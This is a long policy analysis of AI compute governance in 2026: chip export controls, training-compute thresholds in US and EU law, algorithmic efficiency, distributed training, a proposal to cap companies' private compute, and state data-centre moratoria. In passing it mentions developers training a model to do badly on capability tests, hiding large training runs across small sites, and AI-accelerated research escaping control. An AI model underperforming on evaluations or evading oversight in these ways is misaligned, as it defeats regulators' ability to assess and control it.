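Controls could still hurt Chinese developers despite evasion on this scale, and the developers say they do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put much of its own into research. Both men had some interest in saying so, because a shortage excuses a lag and makes a success look better. But their companies' conduct also suggests a shortage, since firms would not pay smugglers' prices or rent machines 2,500 kilometres away if they could get what they needed at home.

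China's own chip production has not filled the gap, on the figures available for 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year. Kessler added that the United States should take little comfort from Huawei's low output, because China was catching up quickly.

The evidence suggests that the controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, and that this has limited the experiments they can run and the customers they can serve more than it has kept them from building capable models such as DeepSeek-V3. If the aim was to slow Chinese AI by some months, the controls have probably had some success. They have not ensured that no Chinese laboratory can train a model with a particular dangerous ability, and the size of a training run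 is in any case an uncertain sign of such abilities.

The November rule is too new to have added to this evidence. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500 notes that nobody yet knows how the Bureau will judge applications, or what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending when the 90 days run out. If the Bureau grants most licences, the rule will work mainly as a register of who rents what. Malaysia may also contribute to such a register, since its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

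### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics, including Nvidia, argue that the controls become less effective over time because they help Huawei. A Chinese company that can buy an H100 has little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei and rewrite its software for it. When Chinese companies can't buy the H100, Huawei gains customers, revenue and engineers who know its products, and it invests the revenue in better chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and called the controls a failure. The OECD's estimate that Huawei's share was 28% in 2025 is consistent with this argument. If the trend continues, China will eventually not need American chips, so withholding them will have no effect. The United States will also have lost what it learns about Chinese AI by supplying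 the chips.

The usual reply is that China had already chosen self-sufficiency. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. It has also discouraged purchases that Washington permitted. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Offering China more chips would therefore not lead it to abandon its own industry.

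Defenders also distinguish demand for Chinese chips from the ability to make them. Controls on finished chips raise demand, as critics correctly argue, but access to lithography machines, advanced factories and memory limits Huawei's output. Extra customers do not give Huawei an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though over a decade their money may help pay for one. On this view, the controls on equipment and memory matter most in the long run, and a government that relaxed them while keeping the ban on chips would raise demand for Chinese chips while making them easier to produce.

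The value of the controls then depends largely on when the dangerous models arrive. If they arrive within a few years, a delay now is valuable even if it causes a rival industry to emerge sooner, in the 2030s. If they arrive later, the controls may have their effect too early and leave China with a complete supply chain of its own that American rules cannot reach. In either case, the controls affect competition between states far more than they affect individuals or small groups who want to misuse an existing model, because a few dozen chips, bought or rented almost anywhere, are enough to run one.

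## Does the size of a training run pick out the dangerous models?

Export rules depend on who buys a chip. A government can also regulate how chips are used, by setting requirements for every training run above a certain number of operations. This training-compute threshold can apply to developers of any nationality, who can tell before training starts whether a model will cross it. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher guide to how much harm it could cause.

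### How a developer calculates the total

The simplest estimate starts from the hardware:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Chips in a training run often average 30 to 40% of their peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An A100, the chip reportedly used for GPT-4, has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At a third of that peak, 25,000 A100s do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 95 days.

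The design of the model gives a second estimate:

total operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the chips do about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. An auditor with access to both the computing bills and the design can make an estimate from each and compare them.

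The developer estimates the size of a training run, usually well in advance because it has to reserve the chips. The EU's AI Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after it crosses the threshold or learns that it will. A regulator that cannot see the developer's records has to trust the developer's figure or guess from public clues, such as the size of its data centres.

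Some rules also depend on how fast a data centre can compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this rate, written FLOPS, from the total operations in a run, written FLOP. A 2023 US executive order used both measures. It required companies to report any data centre capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of its peak rate, a site of that size would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

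### The same number can mean a form or a halt

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status | What follows for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | In force | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government |
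| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force | Publish a report at release, report serious incidents; larger companies also publish a safety plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 | Bill in Congress | Stop training and do not release until a new agency has set rules |

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that its model does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs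 a definite cut-off to decide which models to examine.

The American order used the same approach with a threshold ten times higher. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but the figure remained in state law. California's act counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), would have the Secretary of Energy run a federal evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, the secretary could replace that figure with another definition with Congress's approval.

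*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would use the 10^25 threshold for a much harsher purpose: to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a review process. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by abilities rather than by the threshold.

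*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but the bill lapses with the present Congress in January 2027. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and the president opposes rules of this kind.

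### What the thresholds catch and what they miss

Epoch AI identified over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and developers announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would be about 65 by November 2026, but it has probably risen faster. Models above 10^26 are harder to count because most of the companies likely to have trained them no longer publish how much compute they use. Epoch's mid-2025 estimates put only a few models above that level, including xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A reasonable guess for today is one or two dozen. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

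Most of the models above the lower threshold probably give nobody serious help with mass killing or large-scale sabotage. Anyone has been able to download the largest Llama 3.1 since July 2024, and no known catastrophe has followed. It will always be above 10^25, even as newer models far surpass it. In the EU, this means its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. Read literally, the American bill would make a hospital wait for the new agency before fine-tuning the model to summarise patient records.

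Some highly capable general models fall below the EU threshold. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made from V3 with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning. R1 rivalled OpenAI's best public model of the time in mathematics and programming. Neither DeepSeek model was especially dangerous, but a threshold meant to pick out the most capable models should not miss one as capable as R1.

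Small specialised models are a more serious gap. ESM3, a model of proteins released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. Evo 2, which learned from DNA sequences as a chatbot learns from text, took about twice as many. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Such viruses do not infect people and may help doctors treat bacterial infections. But a model that could do the same for viruses that infect people might be very dangerous without coming near 10^25 operations. The EU's duties would probably not apply to such a model at any size, because they cover only general-purpose models.

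The revoked American order dealt with this through a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A lower threshold for one kind of data is much more precise than applying 10^23 to every model, which would catch hundreds of ordinary language models. But it applies equally to models for designing vaccines and models for designing pathogens, and a developer could try to avoid it by adding enough other text that biological data was no longer the majority. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and no separate one for biology.

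### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Barnett gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large clusters that somebody monitors, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Better algorithms erode both, because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. The estimates Barnett cites run from 3 to 60 times a year. At a steady rate,

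years until the cost falls tenfold = log 10 ÷ log (yearly improvement)

If the computation needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 after two years and one month. At a factor of 10 a year, this would take one year, and at 60, about seven months. A state law with a threshold of 10^26 would stop covering new models with that ability almost at once. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover them until the computation needed fell below that level.

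By then the run would also fit on much less hardware. The American rule on renting chips lets a Chinese company use about 760 H100s without a licence, which would take 13 months to do 10^25 operations. After one more tenfold improvement, the run would take less than six weeks. In Barnett's extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and governing compute would probably be infeasible. A good card might do 3 × 10^21 useful operations in a year. If the compute needed starts at 10^26 operations, it would take more than nine years to fall to that level at a threefold improvement a year, or four and a half years at a tenfold improvement, if either trend lasted that long.

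The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from work on how well models predict text. The figure of 60 is for catching up, meaning how little computing power later models need to match an ability already shown to be possible, and these models may have learned from the leader's outputs as well as from better methods. Catching up matters most when the worry is that a dangerous ability will spread. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress in small models. It found that much of the past improvement depended on scale, so small models had gained far less than large ones.

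A regulator can change the threshold, but whether it should go up or down depends on what the regulator wants to cover. To keep covering a particular ability, it has to lower the threshold as models need less computing to reach that ability, which brings in more and more harmless models. If it wants to keep covering only the leading companies, it has to raise the threshold as their training runs grow, which drops older leading models that are still as capable as before. The Commission can change the EU's figure without a new act. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting a threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computing than earlier models needed. That would make the changes less arbitrary, but the regulator would then need good tests as well as a good count of the computing used.

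### Training spread over several sites

Splitting a training run between data centres does not change the total computation, so the developer's duties stay the same. Google trained the first Gemini models across several of its own sites and disclosed this. But splitting a run makes a dishonest developer harder to catch, because a run on one enormous cluster is hard to hide, while the same run on 50 small clusters could look like ordinary business at each of them.

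Splitting a training run across sites has been difficult because, in ordinary training, all the chips exchange corrections after every small step, which needs very fast links. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes. The sites then average these changes and continue from the same updated model. In the published experiments, this cut communication by a factor of about 500 with little loss of quality.

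In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. By the formula above, the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. No secret run of 10^25 operations is publicly known, and coordinating one would take money, skill and many chips. Distributed training is therefore more of a future problem for thresholds than a present one.

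Barnett lists several possible responses. Governments could monitor smaller clusters too, or cap the memory of unmonitored ones to make it harder to hold a large model in them. Internet providers could look for regular bursts of traffic between sites, though a competent developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for hidden operations. Each response affects more people who are doing nothing wrong. The responses matter most for a prohibition, since a developer that only has to file a report has little reason to evade detection.

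### Abilities that arrive after the count has stopped

The EU's act counts more computing than the first long training run uses. Its recitals, the explanatory text that precedes the articles, also count fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason therefore counts if the developer does it before release. Caputo doubts that the threshold will capture reasoning models unless regulators interpret cumulative training compute quite broadly. That seems too pessimistic about the computing used to train these models, but right about the computing they use to answer, which no law in the table counts.

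Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements that do not come from the underlying model "non-model gains" and divide the current ones into three kinds.

*Inference gain* is the improvement from giving a model more computing while it works on a question. One method has a model write many answers, combine groups of them into better ones, and repeat. Goemans and colleagues report that this method let a small Qwen model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. Training the Qwen model probably took less than 10^24 operations. Goemans and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

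*Systems gain* comes from what people build around a model, such as software tools, elaborate instructions, several copies working together, or fine-tuning for a narrow job. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out its attacks. Designing such a system takes expertise, but the design can spread freely once it is known.

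*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as secret data on pathogens, a government's list of undisclosed software flaws, or special laboratory equipment. The size of the gain is hard to know because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance on one task as much as multiplying the training compute by 1,000. On that task, a model trained with 10^23 operations would match an ordinary model trained with 10^26. The smaller model would not match the larger one at everything, but someone with a single harmful purpose may need only one task.

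There is some limit to using inference gain to evade a threshold. Barnett points out that if a small model needs a lot of computing at inference to become dangerous, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and governments may already be watching those. Systems and asset gains have no such limit, and a threshold misses most of them because they occur after the training compute has been counted.

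### What a first filter is good for

The case for thresholds is strongest when crossing one leads only to a closer look. Developers already know how much computation their training runs use, so reporting it takes little work, and the regulator gets a list of perhaps a few dozen companies to watch instead of thousands. The regulator also gets this list before the models exist. Tests of dangerous abilities are better evidence, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, add that tests can only find the dangers their designers thought of.

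In *A Moving Target*, Leicht criticises lawmakers for repeatedly targeting techniques that developers were about to abandon, and gives the EU's threshold as an example. He argues that other triggers, such as a model's test score or economic effect, are either too vague to plan around or specific enough to manipulate, since a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. Understating the size of a training run is harder, because the developer would have to falsify records that a cloud company, an electricity supplier and hundreds of employees could contradict.

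The most capable models still tend to need the most computing power. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), explain why better algorithms do not remove the advantage of size. A more efficient method lets a small developer match what only a large one could do before, but the large developer can use the same method on its bigger cluster to train a more capable model. New abilities therefore usually appear first in the largest runs, and smaller developers reach them later.

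A threshold is reasonably good at finding whoever is likely to reach a new general ability first, but bad at finding those who follow, and it is bad at finding specialised models at any time. By the tenfold calculation, the government might have roughly two years' warning, or only seven months. That is useful if it uses that time to test the leading model and prepare for cheaper copies. A threshold is a weaker basis for a long prohibition, which would stop many harmless projects from the first day and miss more of the dangerous ones each year.

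### Limiting how a company divides its computing power

A recent proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests regulating what leading companies do with their chips rather than classifying models. The group is mainly worried that companies will use AI to speed up their own AI research until nobody can control the result. Under the rule, companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and a further 25% for safety research whose results and code they publish. That would leave 5% for developing more capable models in private.

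The 70% minimum would be a large change for some companies. Transformer reported an estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute to run models, so its other uses would have to shrink from 56% to 30%. Auditors with employee-level access would check how compute was divided, and the AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh. A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause on training.

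The proposal requires publication because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company that used its published share for capability work would fund all of it, and its rivals would get the results free. But a company may keep its best methods out of safety research that it has to publish, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The share would start at about 5% and rise only if the published work seemed to improve safety more than capability.

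Companies could also abuse the customer share. A friendly outside firm might rent a model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' conversations. It acknowledges that companies could still stockpile data in advance and human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

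A percentage limit slows a company without capping the size of its models. If a company owned the equivalent of a million H100s, 5% would be 50,000 chips. Running at 40% of their peak, they would do about 6 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than the whole training run of Grok 4. A run that size would leave no private computing for the experiments that normally precede it, so the company would progress more slowly. But if the company doubled its fleet, the number of chips in its 5% would double too. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring capabilities regularly and tightening the shares when progress is too fast.

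The paper argues that a second weakness of fixed shares is that most of the time gained would come early, when models are less capable, while a delay is most valuable later. One alternative it suggests is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow progress more as models become more capable. In principle, the paper prefers a limit on each company's assessed risk, but fixed shares are easier to verify. They also apply equally to every leading company, so a hostile government would find it harder to use them against one it disliked.

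The proposal is better suited to the danger it is meant to address than to misuse. It would do nothing about a small biological model made elsewhere. It would also push the leading companies to sell more access to their existing models, which would mean more customers to check and more conversations to screen.

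## What can limits on electricity and data centre construction achieve?

Governments can also limit how much computing power exists by refusing the electricity or the buildings it needs. Several American states tried this in 2026, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI models' capabilities.

### Who can refuse a data centre

A large data centre usually needs a grid connection, and in much of the United States a regional grid operator studies whether the lines and power stations can carry the extra load. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees these operators. In June 2026 it ordered six of them to justify or change their rules for large customers but left siting, retail service and rates to the states, as Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, was not among the six. It answers mainly to the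 state's Public Utility Commission, so a governor of Texas has unusually direct influence over connections.

State environmental agencies can refuse permits. In Texas, the Commission on Environmental Quality regulates air pollution and the stormwater that runs off building sites. A data centre that generates its own electricity from gas needs an air permit for its turbines, and a data centre that buys electricity from the grid generally needs an air permit for its backup generators.

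Counties and towns control zoning. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centres. Its board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline shown alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

State utility commissions decide what large customers pay. Most large projects in Texas had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt to enter ERCOT's planning study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. Texas also plans to require long contracts with a minimum bill and non-refundable payments towards grid equipment, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). A minimum bill makes a company pay for power it has reserved but does not use, which discourages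 it from reserving power in five places to build in one.

Nearly all these powers apply to applications for new connections or permits. A running data centre already has both, so a refusal slows the growth of computing power without reducing it. The effect can take years. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new data centres in the Dublin area around the start of 2022, but sites with existing agreements were still adding machines, and data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024.

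Texas has one power over data centres that are already open. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, lets the grid operator cut their electricity in an emergency. O’Donovan, in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*, traces the law to the winter storm of 2021, when more than 200 people died. But an emergency cut would probably last hours or days. Developers save the progress of a training run frequently, so they would lose little more than the time without electricity.

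### The pauses of 2026

| Measure | Sites covered | What it stops | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Executive Order 62 | 50 megawatts or more | Discretionary state environmental permits | In force until the state finishes a study |
| Maine, L.D. 307 | 20 megawatts or more | State and municipal permits, until November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| Texas, connection pause | Any size | New connections to the main grid | Apparently in force |
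| Texas, permit pause | Any size | State environmental permits | Ended in November |
| Federal moratorium bill | Over 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled equipment, or any site running AI "at scale" | Construction and upgrades | Pending, unlikely to pass |

New York was the first state to pause permitting for large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the order on 14 July and expects the study to take about a year, though the order has no fixed end date (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). It exempts applications that were complete by that day, and data centres used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. It does not affect local permits. Projects that need only routine registrations or coverage under a general permit still have "a clear path forward", according to Davis Polk (2026). The state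 legislature had passed a bill with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts, but Hochul had not signed it when Foley & Lardner wrote in August.

Maine came close to a stricter pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She wrote in her veto letter (Office of the Maine Governor, 2026) that a moratorium was appropriate and that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, a $550 million data centre on the site of a closed paper mill in Jay. The town expected the project to bring at least 100 permanent jobs. On the same day, Mills signed a law that bars data centres from the state's business tax incentives.

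On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid, and allowed none to proceed until the audit was finished. Companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of demand, more than five times the grid's record peak, and data centres made up about 90% of the requests, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). On 21 September Abbott stopped environmental permits as well.

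Two campaign groups found that the environmental agency was still approving some construction permits during the permit pause. The agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants file on paper, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and normal permit review resumed on 16 November. The first permit after that appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern's (2026) *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

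The connection pause is probably still in force, since ERCOT does not expect to complete the audit until 10 December. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January and has promised her own moratorium.

The federal bill goes much further. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed certain other laws. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* called the bill unlikely to advance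 in either chamber. It lapses in January with the present Congress.

### Power bills, water and the danger from AI

Only the federal bill rests mainly on fears about AI itself. Its findings cite an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and several executives' predictions of mass unemployment. Hochul's order is based on the principle that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for grid upgrades that serve large customers. The Maine bill's stated aims were to protect ratepayers, the grid and the environment while allowing responsible development. The Texas audit covers each project's subsidies, power, water, noise and owners, but not the models that will be trained or run there.

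These reasons affect what counts as success. A company that pays for its own power lines, builds its own power station and recycles its water has met most of the objections in Texas, where Abbott wanted to encourage companies to generate their own electricity. These steps do nothing to address fears about the model, because the chips run just as well on private electricity.

Concern about electricity bills may not justify a ban on data centre construction. Life:Powered, an advocacy group that favours building, argues in *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill* that a large customer who pays its full share of a grid's fixed costs reduces what everyone else pays. The reasoning is sound as long as the customer does pay, which would make deposits and minimum bills a better remedy than a pause. A state could then end its moratorium once its tariffs required them, whatever was happening in AI.

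### What 20 megawatts will train

Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100 chips comes to 1.25 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself draws up to 0.7, and the rest goes to other parts of the servers and the network. Their figure leaves out cooling, so the calculation here adds about 12% for cooling and electrical losses, which is reasonable for an efficient modern site. That brings the total to 1.4 kilowatts:

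number of chips = power of the site ÷ power per chip = 20,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 14,300

At 40% of the H100's peak of 990 trillion operations per second, these chips together do about 5.7 × 10^18. They would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three weeks:

10^25 ÷ (5.7 × 10^18) ≈ 1.8 million seconds ≈ 20 days

At 30% of the peak it would take 27 days. The table shows the same calculation for New York's limit and for 75 megawatts, the level at which most of the Texas rules for large customers start to apply.

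| Power of the site | H100s | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to repeat Grok 4's run (5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | 14,300 | 20 days | 2.8 years |
| 50 megawatts | 35,700 | 8 days | 13 months |
| 75 megawatts | 53,600 | 5 to 6 days | 9 months |

Epoch AI puts the limit for an economic training run at about nine months. Within that time, a single site just under 50 megawatts could not repeat Grok 4's training run, but it could complete nearly any smaller run. Even the 20-megawatt site could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about eight days.

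Newer chips do more with the same electricity. Nvidia's B200 needs about 2 kilowatts with overheads, so 20 megawatts will power only 10,000 of them, but each does more than twice the work of an H100. The site would reach 10^25 operations in 13 days. A company can therefore replace the chips in an existing building and increase its computing by about 60% without using more electricity. New York's order covers construction and expansion, so it would probably not prevent this. The federal bill might, because it bars upgrades and counts server racks as part of the data centre.

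Limits on electricity and data centre construction would not stop people from running a finished model, because doing so takes so little power. Thirteen H100 chips, enough to run one copy of a one-terabyte model, draw about 18 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric showers.

### What a megawatt limit cannot distinguish

A chip can draw close to its full power whether it is training a model, answering questions or simulating the weather, so a limit in megawatts applies equally to all of these uses. The Texas connection pause covered AI, cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining alike, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* defined a data centre as any facility that primarily contains equipment to process, store and transmit digital information. If five of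 the 465 projects in the Texas audit were going to train a dangerous model (five is an invented number), about 1% of the paused projects would be ones that posed that danger.

New York's exemptions would cover a data centre that a hospital group built for itself. But many hospitals rent computing from cloud companies, whose data centres also serve shops, banks and AI developers. Those data centres would not qualify, because they are not used "primarily" for medical care. The research exemption could also cover a laboratory that trains models to design viruses.

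The federal bill is better at identifying AI hardware. It covers sites that run AI "at scale", and other sites over 20 megawatts only if they use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Ordinary web servers typically need less than 10 kilowatts per rack, whereas a rack with four eight-chip H100 servers can need about 40. This test would exclude most ordinary data centres, but it would cover a drug company's cluster as well as a chatbot developer's, because both buy the same racks.

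A power shortage may also constrain the wrong activity within a company. If a pause left a developer short of power, it could keep its training runs going and serve fewer customers or charge them more. Students and hospitals would then bear much of the burden, while the training that worried the government continued. A freeze on building also makes existing data centres more valuable, which helps the companies that built early.

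The share of data centre capacity that a pause would remove depends on how far ahead one looks. Life:Powered cites estimates by Cushman & Wakefield, a property firm, that Texas has about 3,400 megawatts of data centres in operation, 4,700 under construction and nearly 29,000 planned. Suppose a third of the planned capacity would otherwise be built, and a pause stopped all of it but nothing already under construction. The pause would then eventually remove about 9,700 of 17,800 megawatts, or 54%. If half of the blocked capacity went ahead with its own power or in another state, the figure would fall to 27%. In the first year, it would be close to zero. These figures cover only Texas, and a developer can train its models in any state.

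Nobody has yet measured how much the pauses delayed AI. The length of a pause is a poor guide. Texas stopped permits for eight weeks, but some of the affected projects would have spent those weeks waiting for turbines or money anyway. A pause also has little effect on projects that would never have been built. The planned capacity in Cushman & Wakefield's estimate is only about 7% of the data centre requests in ERCOT's queue. Kern reports that Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that much of the requested load "will not actually come here".

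### Private power stations and friendlier places

The easiest way round a connection pause is to generate electricity on site. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reported in early 2026 that data centres intending to do this made up about 30% of planned American capacity. It can be done quickly. In 2024, xAI started up its first large cluster, in Memphis, using gas turbines on trailers while it waited for a bigger grid connection. Kern gives the example of a Chevron power plant that will supply Microsoft in Texas without using the grid.

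On-site turbines still need air permits, so a state that wants to close this route has to control permits as well as grid connections. Texas paused both from 21 September to 16 November. It then resumed permits while connections apparently remained on hold, which favours projects that burn their own gas. This may help the grid, but it makes the pause a much weaker limit on computing.

Developers can also move to other states that want the investment, or to one of the about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, where a project may avoid the connection pause. In New York, a company could build two 49-megawatt sites some distance apart and link them, though this would complicate the training run. The federal bill partly addresses this by adding together connected sites under the same ownership.

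Limits on data centres in one country can push construction into another. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for power and land, and started again on stricter terms in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, which within a few years had one of the fastest-growing clusters in Asia. Singapore protected its own grid, as it intended, but much of the computing went to a country with fewer checks. Malaysia later became one of the places where American officials worried about Chinese companies renting AI chips.

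A national moratorium would stop companies from avoiding the limits by building in a neighbouring state, but they could still build abroad. Sanders's bill addresses this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at present would probably mean every country. Companies could still use chips that are already abroad or that other countries' firms can make without American permission. Even so, the bill is the only one of the five measures that seriously addresses evasion abroad, though it would severely burden harmless users.

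### Electricity and heat as evidence

Electricity may be more useful for finding large AI sites than for limiting them. The Texas audit asked each project more than 250 questions, including who owned it, and 95% of the projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The state now knows much about who plans to build what, but the public may learn much less, since only six of more than 400 projects had agreed by 3 December to let ERCOT publish their answers. ERCOT then offered to publish each site's county instead of its coordinates. A further question about the number and type of AI chips would have taken little effort to add and would have been useful to a regulator worried about AI.

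Inspectors can also use meter readings to check how many chips an owner declares. Dividing a site's peak draw by 1.4 kilowatts gives a rough upper limit on the number of H100s it can be running. If an owner declares 10,000 chips but the site draws 40 megawatts, enough for about 28,000, an inspector has a reason to visit. A low reading is weaker evidence that a site has few chips, because it may hold many that are idle or waiting for power.

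Satellite images can help estimate a data centre's power where there is no meter to read. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, which the owner removes with chillers and fans, usually outdoors. Epoch AI counts and measures this equipment in satellite images, estimates how much heat it can remove, and uses that to estimate the site's power. It checks the result against permits and company statements. When Oracle told investors in September that six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, were complete, Epoch AI put their capacity at 618 megawatts. It also estimated that the last two buildings came into use around 1 November, which Oracle has not confirmed.

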